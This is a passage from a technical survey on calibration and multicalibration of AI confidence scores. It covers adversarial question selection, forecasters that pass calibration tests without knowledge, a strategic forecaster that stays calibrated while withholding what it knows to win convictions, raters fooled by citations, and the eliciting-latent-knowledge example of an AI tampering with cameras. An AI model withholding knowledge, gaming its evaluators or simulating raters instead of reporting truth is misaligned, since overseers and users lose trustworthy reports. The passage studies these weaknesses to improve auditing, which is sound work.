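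Xia and colleagues found an opposite and more serious weakness. When a model gave two answers with different meanings to the same question, most scores hardly changed. Ordinary calibration does not detect this. In a simulation, a score that reflected only the question's difficulty had a calibration error of 0.01. Multicalibration could detect the problem with groups based on the answer or the reasoning, but not with groups based only on the question.

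### Adversarial prompts

No guarantee for a finished set of scores covers adversarial prompts, and a simple result proved by Afrin and Shihab partly explains why. Suppose every question in a new domain looks the same, and the model is right either 25% or 75% of the time. Without labels, the two cases produce identical data, so any method must give the same score in both, and that score is off by at least 25 points in one of them.

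An attacker can create such a situation on purpose. Suppose the dosage assistant's 60% score for children's doses is correct on average. An attacker who tries many questions can keep the 40% that the assistant gets wrong and send only those. The score stays at 60%, but every answer is wrong. In the reweighting formula, w is 2.5 for the wrong answers and 0 for the right ones. No group in the collection comes close to separating the wrong answers from the right ones, since the patches would otherwise have lowered the wrong answers' scores.

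Online forecasters, which learn each outcome before making the next forecast, have a guarantee that holds even against an adversary. But it limits only their average error over a long run, so an attacker who needs a single confident wrong answer may still get it.

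## Passing the tests while withholding or misleading

An attacker can defeat a calibrated score by choosing the questions. The forecaster may also have a reason to game the tests. Calibration checks can miss both a forecaster that knows nothing but poses as an expert and one that knows a great deal but reveals only part of it.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

Suppose that it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points, so a forecaster who always chooses a definite number cannot be calibrated. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that the forecaster can solve this problem by drawing each forecast at random, provided the weather cannot depend on the result of that day's draw. Some method that uses no knowledge of the weather then brings the forecasts as close as desired to the observed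 frequencies on every possible sequence.

The simplest proof is Sergiu Hart's from 1995, recounted in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022). It treats forecasting as a game against Nature over a fixed number of days, with forecasts limited to a grid such as multiples of 1%. If Nature had to reveal its method first, including how it would react to past forecasts, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the grid. In a long enough game, these forecasts would be nearly calibrated. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that a player who may randomise is at no disadvantage going first in such a game. There must therefore be a single random method that is nearly calibrated whatever Nature does. The proof shows that this method exists but does not construct it.

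*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends this argument beyond calibration to any test that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. The test must end after a fixed number of days, and the forecaster must know the test in advance. If reporting the true probabilities always gives at least a 95% chance of passing, then a forecaster who doesn't know them can use a randomized method that has at least the same chance on every sequence of outcomes.

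For example, a one-day test might pass a forecaster whose forecast is on the right side of 50%. A truthful forecaster who knows the chance of rain will favour the likelier outcome and pass at least half the time. Someone with no knowledge of that chance can flip a coin, announce 100% for heads and 0% for tails, and pass exactly half the time whatever the weather, which matches the truthful forecaster's worst case.

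The theorem covers only tests that are safe for every truthful forecaster, and such tests cannot require more accuracy than the least predictable weather allows. This rules out a test that requires 90 correct days out of 100. An expert who can foresee the weather would pass it every time, but if each day's weather is a coin toss, a truthful forecaster will almost certainly fail.

### Why a predictable verdict is worthless to the tester

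These results help someone who only wants calibrated forecasts, but *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) explains why they are a problem for someone who wants to find out who has knowledge. It describes a tester who offers a forecaster a reward, with a larger penalty if the forecasts fail. Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 10, and a truthful forecaster passes 99% of the time. An expert expects to gain 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9 and accepts. But an ignorant forecaster who randomises well can guarantee the same expected gain, so the offer attracts both.

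Choosing the test at random doesn't solve this if the tests use only the forecasts actually made. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a forecaster who knows the odds of each test being chosen can still find a method that will probably pass. Another approach is to offer forecasters a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes, instead of setting a pass mark, and see who accepts. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that such a contract can attract experts and deter charlatans when the experts can acquire more information.

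### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

One way around Sandroni's theorem is to use a test with no deadline. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) presents such a test, and Olszewski and Sandroni later gave one with an explicit formula. Before the first day, the forecaster hands over a theory that gives a forecast for every possible history. The tester has a numbered list of infinite weather sequences, chosen so that any finite stretch of weather is the beginning of at least one.

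In a simplified version, the test rejects the theory if the weather follows sequence number i for a long stretch and then departs from it. A stretch is long if the theory assigned a probability of at most 1/2^(7+i) to the weather following the sequence that far and then departing. These probabilities add up to at most 1/128 over the whole list, so the test rejects a true theory less than 1% of the time. Even if an ignorant forecaster chooses its theory at random, some stretch of the first sequence is long under nearly all the theories it might choose. If the weather follows the sequence for that stretch and then departs, the forecaster almost certainly fails.

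If the test had a deadline, the forecaster could pass it by choosing a theory that assigns a little probability to weather that departs from each listed sequence only after the deadline. The test also requires the predictions the theory would have made if the listed sequence had continued. Shmaya proved that no ordinary test can avoid this, because an ignorant forecaster can pass every test that uses only the actual forecasts and outcomes. Human forecasters do not publish predictions for days that never happened, but an auditor can get such predictions from a computer program by running it on an invented history.

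These tests guarantee little in practice. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that some sequences would make an ignorant forecaster fail, not that it is likely to fail or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. Dekel and Feinberg's test also relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. If a theory gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and every third day is dry and the rest are wet, nobody can work out whether that test rejects the theory.

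### Limits on computing power

The minimax argument also doesn't account for how much computation the random method needs. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) gives a quick test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing without solving computationally hard problems.

Suppose the wet and dry days encode a number in binary, followed by its prime factors. The test fails a forecaster if the correct factors appear after it saw the number and gave them less than a 1% chance. A truthful forecaster fails less than 1% of the time, because when it gives the correct factors less than a 1% chance, they appear less than 1% of the time. The test is fast, since it only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime. But any number could come up, so to pass, an ignorant forecaster has to give the right factors of every number at least a 1% chance. Anyone could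 then factor a number by simulating the weather from these forecasts a few hundred times and checking the results.

Another version requires the forecaster to solve any problem in PSPACE, so the conclusion does not depend on factoring being hard. Fortnow and Vohra also show that a test with somewhat more computing time than the forecaster can defeat the forecaster. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, the test uses a sequence in which each day's weather is an outcome the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half. After ten days, the forecaster has given that sequence a probability below one in a thousand. Ignorant forecasters can still pass calibration tests with very little computation.

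### Comparing two forecasters

A tester with two forecasters has a much easier task. Suppose one says 80% or 20% each day, and the other always says 50%. The first gives the actual weather a probability of 80% on four days out of five, and 20% on the rest. Each day the tester divides the first forecaster's probability for the actual weather by the second's. The ratio is 1.6 when the first gave 80% and 0.4 when it gave 20%. The product of the ratios is about 7 after ten days and over 15,000 after 50.

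Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that a simple test based on reputation can identify which of two forecasters is informed. The test reaches any desired precision in a fixed time, without using predictions about days that never happened. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others predicted. In the example, the 50% forecasts are 30 points too low on days when the other forecaster said 80%. This test amounts to multicalibration with groups defined by a rival's forecasts.

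Both methods need an informed forecaster to compare with. If neither knows anything, the tester learns only which one guessed better.

### What a frozen predictor cannot fake

Dwork and colleagues point out that a distinguisher is stricter than a test in this literature. A forecaster aims to pass a test as often as possible, so it only has to do as well as a truthful forecaster does in its worst case. With a distinguisher, the results on real outcomes must match the results on outcomes simulated from the forecasts. The coin-flipping forecaster therefore fails, because its forecasts always agree with the simulated outcomes but agree with the real ones only half of the time.

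Even this stricter standard does not require knowledge if the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, as in Farina and Perdomo's online method.

These methods depend on adjusting to their past errors, which they can't do in an audit where the developer freezes the predictor and the auditor then checks it on fresh data. The simplest defensive forecaster only reacts to its past errors, so once frozen it forecasts either 100% or 0% every day. If it rains on half of the new days, it is off by 50 points. Relatedly, *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that when the order of the data carries no information, as when cases are independent, there is a test that uses only the forecasts actually made, that an informed forecaster is likely to pass, and that no ignorant forecaster can count on passing.

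A frozen predictor that passes on fresh cases has therefore probably learned something, though perhaps no more than the tests require. Plain calibration requires learning only the overall frequency, as in the constant forecaster example. Passing is weaker evidence of learning if the developer keeps adjusting the predictor after seeing the audit's results and the auditor reuses the same cases.

### A calibrated forecaster who misleads a judge

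Freezing the predictor does not stop a forecaster from withholding information. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. In the original, the prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly, but the same numbers work for a forecaster.

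Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the forecaster knows which ones, and the judge convicts whenever the forecast is at least 50%. The forecaster says 50% for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and 0% for the other 40. Half of the people at 50% are guilty and nobody at 0% is, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The judge convicts 60 people, although only 30 are guilty.

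| Forecaster | Forecasts | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% for all 100 | 0 | 70 | 0.21 |
| Strategic | 50% for 60, 0% for 40 | 60 | 70 | 0.15 |
| Truthful | 100% for 30, 0% for 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.00 |

No calibrated forecaster can get more than 60 convictions. Everyone convicted has a forecast of at least 50%, so at least half of them must be guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts with the strategic forecaster but would also reach 70 by acquitting everyone, so the judge gains nothing from the forecaster's knowledge.

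The forecaster is dishonest because it says 50% about 60 people whose guilt or innocence it knows for certain. The judge cannot discover this from the record. Among the people given a 50% forecast, convicting and acquitting are equally good, so no other way of using the forecasts would have led to more correct verdicts.

### Blurring is allowed, exaggeration is not

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) works out in general how far a forecaster can depart from the truth and still be calibrated. In one example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, so a truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% instead fails the calibration test, but one who says 60% and 40% can pass by using each number for a mix of the two kinds of day. For instance, two days with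 a true chance of 80% and one with 20% average 60%, so forecasting 60% for all three is calibrated.

They prove that when the frequencies converge, a forecaster can pass the test in the long run if and only if its forecasts are such averages of truthful ones. A calibrated forecaster can therefore claim less certainty than it has, but not more.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor has to commit to a method that the judge knows. Jain and Perchet's receiver knows neither the forecaster's method nor the true probabilities, and only checks the track record for calibration. If the penalty for failing is large enough, an informed forecaster can still achieve the full persuasion payoff, so the calibration test can replace the commitment. An uninformed forecaster can also pass, but it can gain less. In the courtroom example, it could safely give every defendant a 30% chance of being guilty,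 but the judge would then convict no one.

Another of their examples is a financial platform that predicts whether the market will be high or low. The true chance of a high market is always 95% or 5%. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer while they look for more information. For some weightings of these two aims, the best strategy among the calibrated ones is to say only 85% or 15%. When the true chance is 95%, the platform says 85% eight times out of nine and 15% the ninth time. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated even though some of them favor the less likely outcome.

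The receiver might ignore the stated numbers and do whatever has worked best after each message. Jain and Perchet show that this can be worse. In their example, the forecaster uses two messages consistently for the first half of the game, then swaps their meanings. The receiver adapts slowly, and the forecaster's average payoff rises from 2, the most it can get under the calibration test, to about 2.5.

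Decision calibration, a weaker form of calibration, requires forecasts to be right on average among the cases that lead to each decision. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that with a single receiver, the forecaster gains nothing from the weaker rule, because they can turn any perfectly decision-calibrated predictor into a fully calibrated one with the same expected payoff. In the courtroom, the forecaster would replace the forecasts of everyone the judge convicts with their average, and do the same for everyone the judge acquits.

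### When multicalibration exposes the withholding

Multicalibration limits this strategy when a group in the collection helps separate the guilty from the innocent. Suppose the police found fingerprints at the scene from 24 of the 30 guilty defendants and 14 of the 70 innocent ones. If the forecaster picks the 30 innocent people for its 50% forecasts at random, about 6 of them will have left fingerprints. About 30 people then have both fingerprints at the scene and a 50% forecast. Since 24 of them are guilty, their forecast should be about 80%, and the forecaster fails the multicalibration test.

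The forecaster can still adapt, but it has fewer options because at least half of those convicted within each group must now be guilty. Of the 38 people with fingerprints, 24 are guilty, so a forecast of 63% for all 38 is accurate and the judge convicts them all. Among the 62 people without fingerprints, the forecaster can forecast 50% for the 6 who are guilty and for 6 who are innocent.

| What the groups can pick out | Most convictions possible | Innocent people convicted |
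|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 30 |
| Fingerprints | 50 | 20 |
| Guilt itself | 30 | 0 |

An honest forecaster who knew only about the fingerprints would also say 63% for the first 38 people, leading to 38 convictions, 14 of them of innocent people. Those 14 errors come from weak evidence. The other 12 convictions in the middle row come from information available to the forecaster but not to the tests.

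A forecaster more capable than its testers may recognise guilt from a pattern in the files that no test in the class can compute, or from information outside the files. If it still forecasts 50%, the tests cannot distinguish it from an honest forecaster who can't tell the 60 people apart. Outcome indistinguishability sets a minimum for how informative the predictions must be, which depends on what the tests can compute. The forecaster can therefore withhold more without failing if it improves and the tests do not.

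An auditor might notice that the forecaster correctly assigns 0% to 40 people whom no available rule could clear. This proves the forecaster has information the tests lack, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster is also withholding information about the other 60. A test that can read the forecaster's code has a better chance of detecting this. If the program first determines who is guilty and then blurs the result, a test could run only the first part, but it would have to find that part and have enough computing power to run it.

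### Demanding accuracy as well

The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy as well as calibration. Foster and Hart argue that testers who want to identify expertise should use the Brier score, because anyone can make the calibration error arbitrarily small. They split the score into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part measures how well the forecaster separates cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. The strategic forecaster's score of 0.15 comes entirely from the refinement part, so recalibrating cannot reduce it.

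Telling the truth would be the best strategy for a forecaster that cared only about its Brier score, but this one also wants convictions. Suppose it gains 1 from each conviction and loses c times the squared error in each case. The truth then scores 30 and the calibrated strategy scores 60 − 15c, so honesty is better only if c is above 2. Without the calibration check, c would have to be above 4, because the forecaster could say 50% about innocent people without including any guilty ones, and would lose only c/4 for each extra conviction. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to outweigh what the forecaster stands to gain, which the tester may not know.

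A pass mark for accuracy has the same problem that underlies Sandroni's theorem. An honest forecaster who can clear 40 people but knows nothing more about the other 60 also has a Brier score of 0.15, so any mark that passes this forecaster also passes the strategic one. A stricter mark would reject honest forecasters whenever the cases are hard, and the tester doesn't know how hard they are. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make truthful forecasting the best strategy.

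A second forecaster with the same knowledge but no interest in convictions would expose the strategic one, because its forecasts would identify the 30 innocent people hidden among those given a 50% forecast. A tester who relies on the most capable system available may have no equally knowledgeable forecaster to compare it with, except perhaps another copy, which might withhold information for the same reasons.

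## Claims whose truth is never observed

A forecaster who withholds information can still fail if someone finds the right test, but no test works without outcomes. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use a form of the definition that shows where the outcome enters. A predictor p is multicalibrated with tolerance ε if, for every group c and every weight w that depends on the score,

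|E[c(x) × w(p(x)) × (y − p(x))]| ≤ ε

Here c(x) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, w lies between −1 and 1, and y is the recorded outcome. An auditor can compute everything except y from the cases and the predictions. Tests for outcome indistinguishability (OI) also need y.

Suppose a hospital records outcomes for half of its cases, and someone replaces every prediction p for the other half with 1 − p. Every check against the recorded outcomes gives the same result as before. A predictor that passes these checks might therefore be right about all of the unrecorded cases or wrong about all of them.

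### Five kinds of missing outcome

| Kind of claim | Example | Why there is no record |
|---|---|---|
| Late outcome | "There is a 20% chance of a new pandemic by the end of 2028" | The date has not come |
| Counterfactual | "This patient would have lived with radiotherapy" | The patient did not get radiotherapy |
| Own reasoning or internal state | "I checked the dose against the patient's weight" | Nobody can yet read the computation reliably |
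| Contested or evaluative | "The second summary is fairer" | People disagree about what would settle it |
| Selective recording | "This applicant would repay a loan" | The bank refused the loan |

When outcomes arrive late, we can wait for them unless someone has to act first. When outcomes are recorded for only some cases, we can easily work out how much uncertainty the missing ones leave. If a bank lends to half of its applicants and 90% of those repay, the share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The bank can narrow this range by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse.

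More records do not help determine whether an evaluative claim is true, such as the claim that one answer is better than another. A developer can still predict how people will vote, and the labels in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* are such votes, but a calibrated forecast of a vote does not show that one answer is better.

For claims about a model's internal state, the nearest substitute for observing the truth is to compare the model's outputs with each other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from a large number of responses, then measures how much of that belief a single stated probability conveys. The stated probability accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance in the best models, but much less in weak ones. The result for the best models is encouraging for honest confidence scores. However, the inferred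 belief also comes from the model's outputs, so a model that distorted all of them in the same way could also score well on this measure.

### When raters supply the labels

When the truth can't be observed, developers often ask people to judge the answers, then use those verdicts as labels. The mathematics stays the same, but y now means "the rater approved". The guarantee becomes that no allowed test can distinguish the raters' verdicts from verdicts simulated with the predictor.

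Suppose a medical assistant writes 1,000 answers, and half of them cite a study. In each half, 300 answers are right and 200 are wrong. The raters judge the answers without citations perfectly, but citations impress them, and they approve 100 of the wrong answers that have one. They are therefore fooled by 20% of the answers in that group. Here are two predictors, one that gives the true frequencies and one that gives the approval rates:

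| | Right | Approved | Truth predictor | Verdict predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Citation | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Brier score against verdicts | | | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Brier score against the truth | | | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Suppose also that nothing else about an answer helps to predict the verdict. The verdict predictor then gives every answer its exact chance of approval, so even a test with unlimited computing power has zero advantage against it. The truth predictor fails because the test "the answer cites a study and the rater approved it" outputs 1 on 40% of the real records but only 30% of the simulated ones.

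Adding groups can make the predictions less accurate. If "all answers" is the only group, the patching algorithm gives every answer a score of 70%, which is 10 points too high everywhere. If "cites a study" is added as a second group, the algorithm gives some answers 60% and others 80%, and the Brier score against the truth rises from 0.25 to 0.26. If the labels had been accurate, the same change would have improved the predictions.

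A specialist who is not fooled by citations could expose the problem by rechecking 100 of the cited answers. About 60 would be right, give or take 5, which is clearly below 80. The problem is much harder to expose when no such specialist exists.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system that has information its human evaluators cannot see. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering.

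The proposal is to train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the model's internal representation. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters fit those answers. A direct translator converts what the model represents into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers on every training example, so they have the same loss and no OI test on those examples can distinguish them. They disagree when a plan is too sophisticated for people to understand.

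If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistakes, as the verdict predictor does in the citation example. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool the added cameras too.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. It defines an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. With enough capability and information, a system's best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly its true ones. This gives some reason to hope that rewarding true answers would teach honesty.

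Two theorems limit that hope for "robustly capable" systems, which behave optimally for their training goal under every change of circumstances. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, the system may still simulate the evaluator. For example, an engineer may label every training program correctly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. A model trained on those labels could have learned to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct.

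The second theorem shows that a simulator is possible, not that it is likely. It also assumes that the training method does not favor one system over another that is equally capable. The theorem therefore does not apply to a method that inspects the model's internal activity, or to one that tends to find direct translators because they are simpler.

However, methods that look inside a model often still need labels. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could separate right answers from wrong ones when trained on correctness labels, but not when trained on a measure of the model's uncertainty, because models can be confidently wrong.

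*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and then asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Since no real evaluator is ideal, the model must extrapolate in that last step, and the ambiguity between translating and simulating can return.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sometimes people do record the outcome, but the forecast has influenced it. Perdomo and others named this "performative prediction" in 2020. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) gives the example of US school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate. If a district then helps those students and they graduate, accurate forecasts look wrong.

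A self-fulfilling forecast, by contrast, passes OI tests because it makes itself accurate. Suppose depositors watch a public forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, they stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it is above 50%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time. A forecaster who says 5% about every bank passes every OI test. So does one who says 95%, even though that forecast causes most of the banks to fail.

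Medicine has less dramatic versions. An example from van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous but respond better to treatment. With invented numbers, six-month survival might look like this:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without |
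|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing (50 patients) | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing (50 patients) | 70% | 65% |

At first, every patient gets radiotherapy, and 55 of 100 survive. A model fitted to these records predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% for the rest. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital then reserves radiotherapy for patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it, and their survival falls to 20%, so only 45 of 100 patients survive.

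The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. A calibration check would show that the 40% forecast is now too high. But if the hospital refits the model to the new records, the forecast drops to 20%, the model passes the check, and the wrong patients still go without treatment.

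Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in a simple setting like this one, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Its forecasts can stay calibrated only if the changes in treatment did not affect anyone's outcome. A model can therefore lose calibration after deployment because it improved outcomes.

Withholding treatment because of a forecast may also hide later progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that reserves a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. If the machines improve enough to help patients below that threshold, nobody finds out. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, which works only while some doctors still treat patients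 with poor forecasts.

Kim and Perdomo's solution is a predictor that takes a case and a decision and returns the probability of the outcome if someone makes that decision. A user with any loss in a stated class can then pick the best decision, as with an ordinary omnipredictor. The losses may even conflict, as when one user wants to forecast the outcome accurately and another wants to change it. They prove that such predictors exist and that their size does not depend on how complicated Nature is.

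Learning one requires data with randomly assigned decisions. A trial of radiotherapy would reveal all four numbers in the table and show that treating only the fast-growing tumours saves 52 or 53 patients instead of 45. Random assignment lets researchers test counterfactual claims as averages over groups, although nobody learns what would have happened to a particular patient. Random assignment may also be unethical or impractical. The theory also assumes that decisions affect only outcomes and not which cases turn up, so it does not cover applicants who change their behaviour to get a better score.

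### Labels with a known error process

Futami and Ishida show that complete labels are not always necessary. One of their methods needs only some cases in which the event happened, a separate unlabelled sample, and the overall frequency π of the event. Since y is 0 whenever the event does not happen, the quantity in the definition of multicalibration can be rewritten as

E[c × w × (y − p)] = π × E[c × w, over cases where the event happened] − E[c × w × p, over all cases]

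The second average contains no outcomes, so the auditor can estimate it from unlabelled data. Suppose the hospital assistant answers every question about drug doses with 90% confidence, and the auditor knows that 90% of its answers are right. The auditor also has a sample of confirmed right answers, but needs no confirmed wrong ones. Questions about children make up 13.3% of that sample and 20% of the unlabelled sample. With w = 1, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.133 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.06. Dividing by the group's share of 0.2 gives −0.3, so the children's scores are 30 points too high.

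The estimated error depends on the assumptions about the labels. If the auditor wrongly believes that 95% of answers are right, the estimate is 27 points, which is still useful. A biased sample distorts the estimate more. If pharmacists find adult doses easier to confirm, so that only 8% of the confirmed answers concern children, the estimate becomes 54 points.

Another version of the method uses two unlabelled samples with different, known proportions of events, and a third uses only positive cases, each with a probability. A patching algorithm can use the same corrections in all three versions, and it needs about log(groups × score weights)/ε⁴ cases from each source. Futami and Ishida tested the methods on four tabular datasets with six kinds of predictor, and on larger models for images and text. When the label process matched the assumptions, the estimates were mostly close to those from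 full labels. They were less reliable when the method needed a probability for each case, probably because those probabilities came from another imperfect model. Futami and Ishida created the weak labels by hiding information from complete datasets, so they knew the label process far better than most developers would.

The same idea can correct for raters who make mistakes. In the citation example, the raters approve half of the wrong answers that cite a study and never reject a right one. The correction then gives (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 60%, which is the true frequency. But it requires knowing the error rate for that group. Over all answers, the raters approve 25% of the wrong ones. Using this average for both groups gives 73% for answers with citations and 47% for those without, and both are wrong. Measuring the rate within the group requires true labels for some of its answers, so a specialist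 is still needed.

### Checking answers against each other

Related answers can be checked for contradictions even when nobody knows the truth. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, at least one of the two must be off by 5 points or more. Inconsistency therefore gives a lower bound on the error, but checking consistency can't give an upper bound, because coherent probabilities can still be far from Nature's.

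*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven recent language models obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a news source being careful, and puts the probability that a claim is true at 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it is not. The claim's overall probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. Each question was put to the model separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. The answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, while those from some other models were substantially inconsistent.

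Potash's items had known answers, so they show how well inconsistency indicates error. Within each model, the rank correlation between inconsistency and error was between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because two estimates that disagree cannot both be right. Asking the same question in three wordings helped separate instability, which averaging can reduce, from contradictions that persist.

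Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways to reconcile a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to related questions about future events:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to revise forecasts using their reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
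| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |

Forecasts violate nesting when, for instance, they give "wins by at least 5%" a higher probability than "wins by at least 1%". The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The best method lost most of its advantage when it was not given the forecaster's reasoning. It was also trained on the outcomes of resolved questions, so the 9.3% gain does not come from consistency alone.

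Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues hoped to use consistency as an early measure of accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between this measure and the Brier score across forecasters was 0.92 on one dataset and 0.71 on another. For the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on the first dataset and −0.36 on the second. They also built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve in 2028.

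Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes several of their checks. Correcting forecasts to pass particular checks did not reliably improve accuracy or performance on other checks. The checks may also become less informative as models improve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably.

Checking whether a model repeats its answer has the same weakness as logical checks, because wrong answers can pass. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in many variants, for example with the options reordered or the text translated. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across variants. Keeping only consistent answers lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, a worthwhile reduction that still left most of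 the errors. Asking a second model did not solve the problem, because both models were consistently wrong on 159 items, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

Consistency may be least reliable on hard questions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), 52 of 61 consistent results on hard tasks were wrong by the paper's scoring. The high error rate follows partly from the definition of a hard task, which was one where models succeeded less than 40% of the time.

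Agreement between models can still be useful for training. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict others' answers. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by this score, without true labels. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. A 135-million-parameter model serving as the method's expert gave better results than a 7-billion-parameter model acting as an ordinary judge. Errors shared by models could still undermine the method, because a common misconception also helps to predict others' answers.

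### Certificates that a weak checker can verify

Some claims come with evidence that anyone can check, such as two factors that show a large number is not prime. This evidence supplies the missing outcome, so users need neither a calibrated score nor trust in the system.

Randomness lets a checker with little computing power verify more claims. Suppose the claim is that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Computing the product in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half of the time, so the probability that 20 random lists all miss the error is below one in a million. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast checker using randomness can verify any claim in PSPACE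 by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover.

These methods work because they have been proven to accept false claims only rarely. A language model's judgment that an argument is convincing comes with no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues used smaller models to validate material from larger ones, citing evidence that checking is easier than generating. This may be a sensible way to save compute, but without a proven limit on how often the checker errs, its verdicts come with no more guarantee than any other rater's labels.

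A certificate also covers only the formal statement it proves. A proof that a program meets its specification does not protect against a dangerous case the specification omits, and someone has to judge whether there is such a case. Most claims about patients, banks or elections have no certificate, so the lack of one is not evidence that a claim is false.

### From resolved questions to unresolved ones

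When outcomes arrive late, the natural approach is to check a forecaster on resolved questions and assume that its calibration carries over to unresolved ones. The reweighting argument for multicalibrated predictors supports this assumption if the two sets of questions overlap in kind and questions with the same input features have the same chance of a yes answer, whether or not they have resolved.

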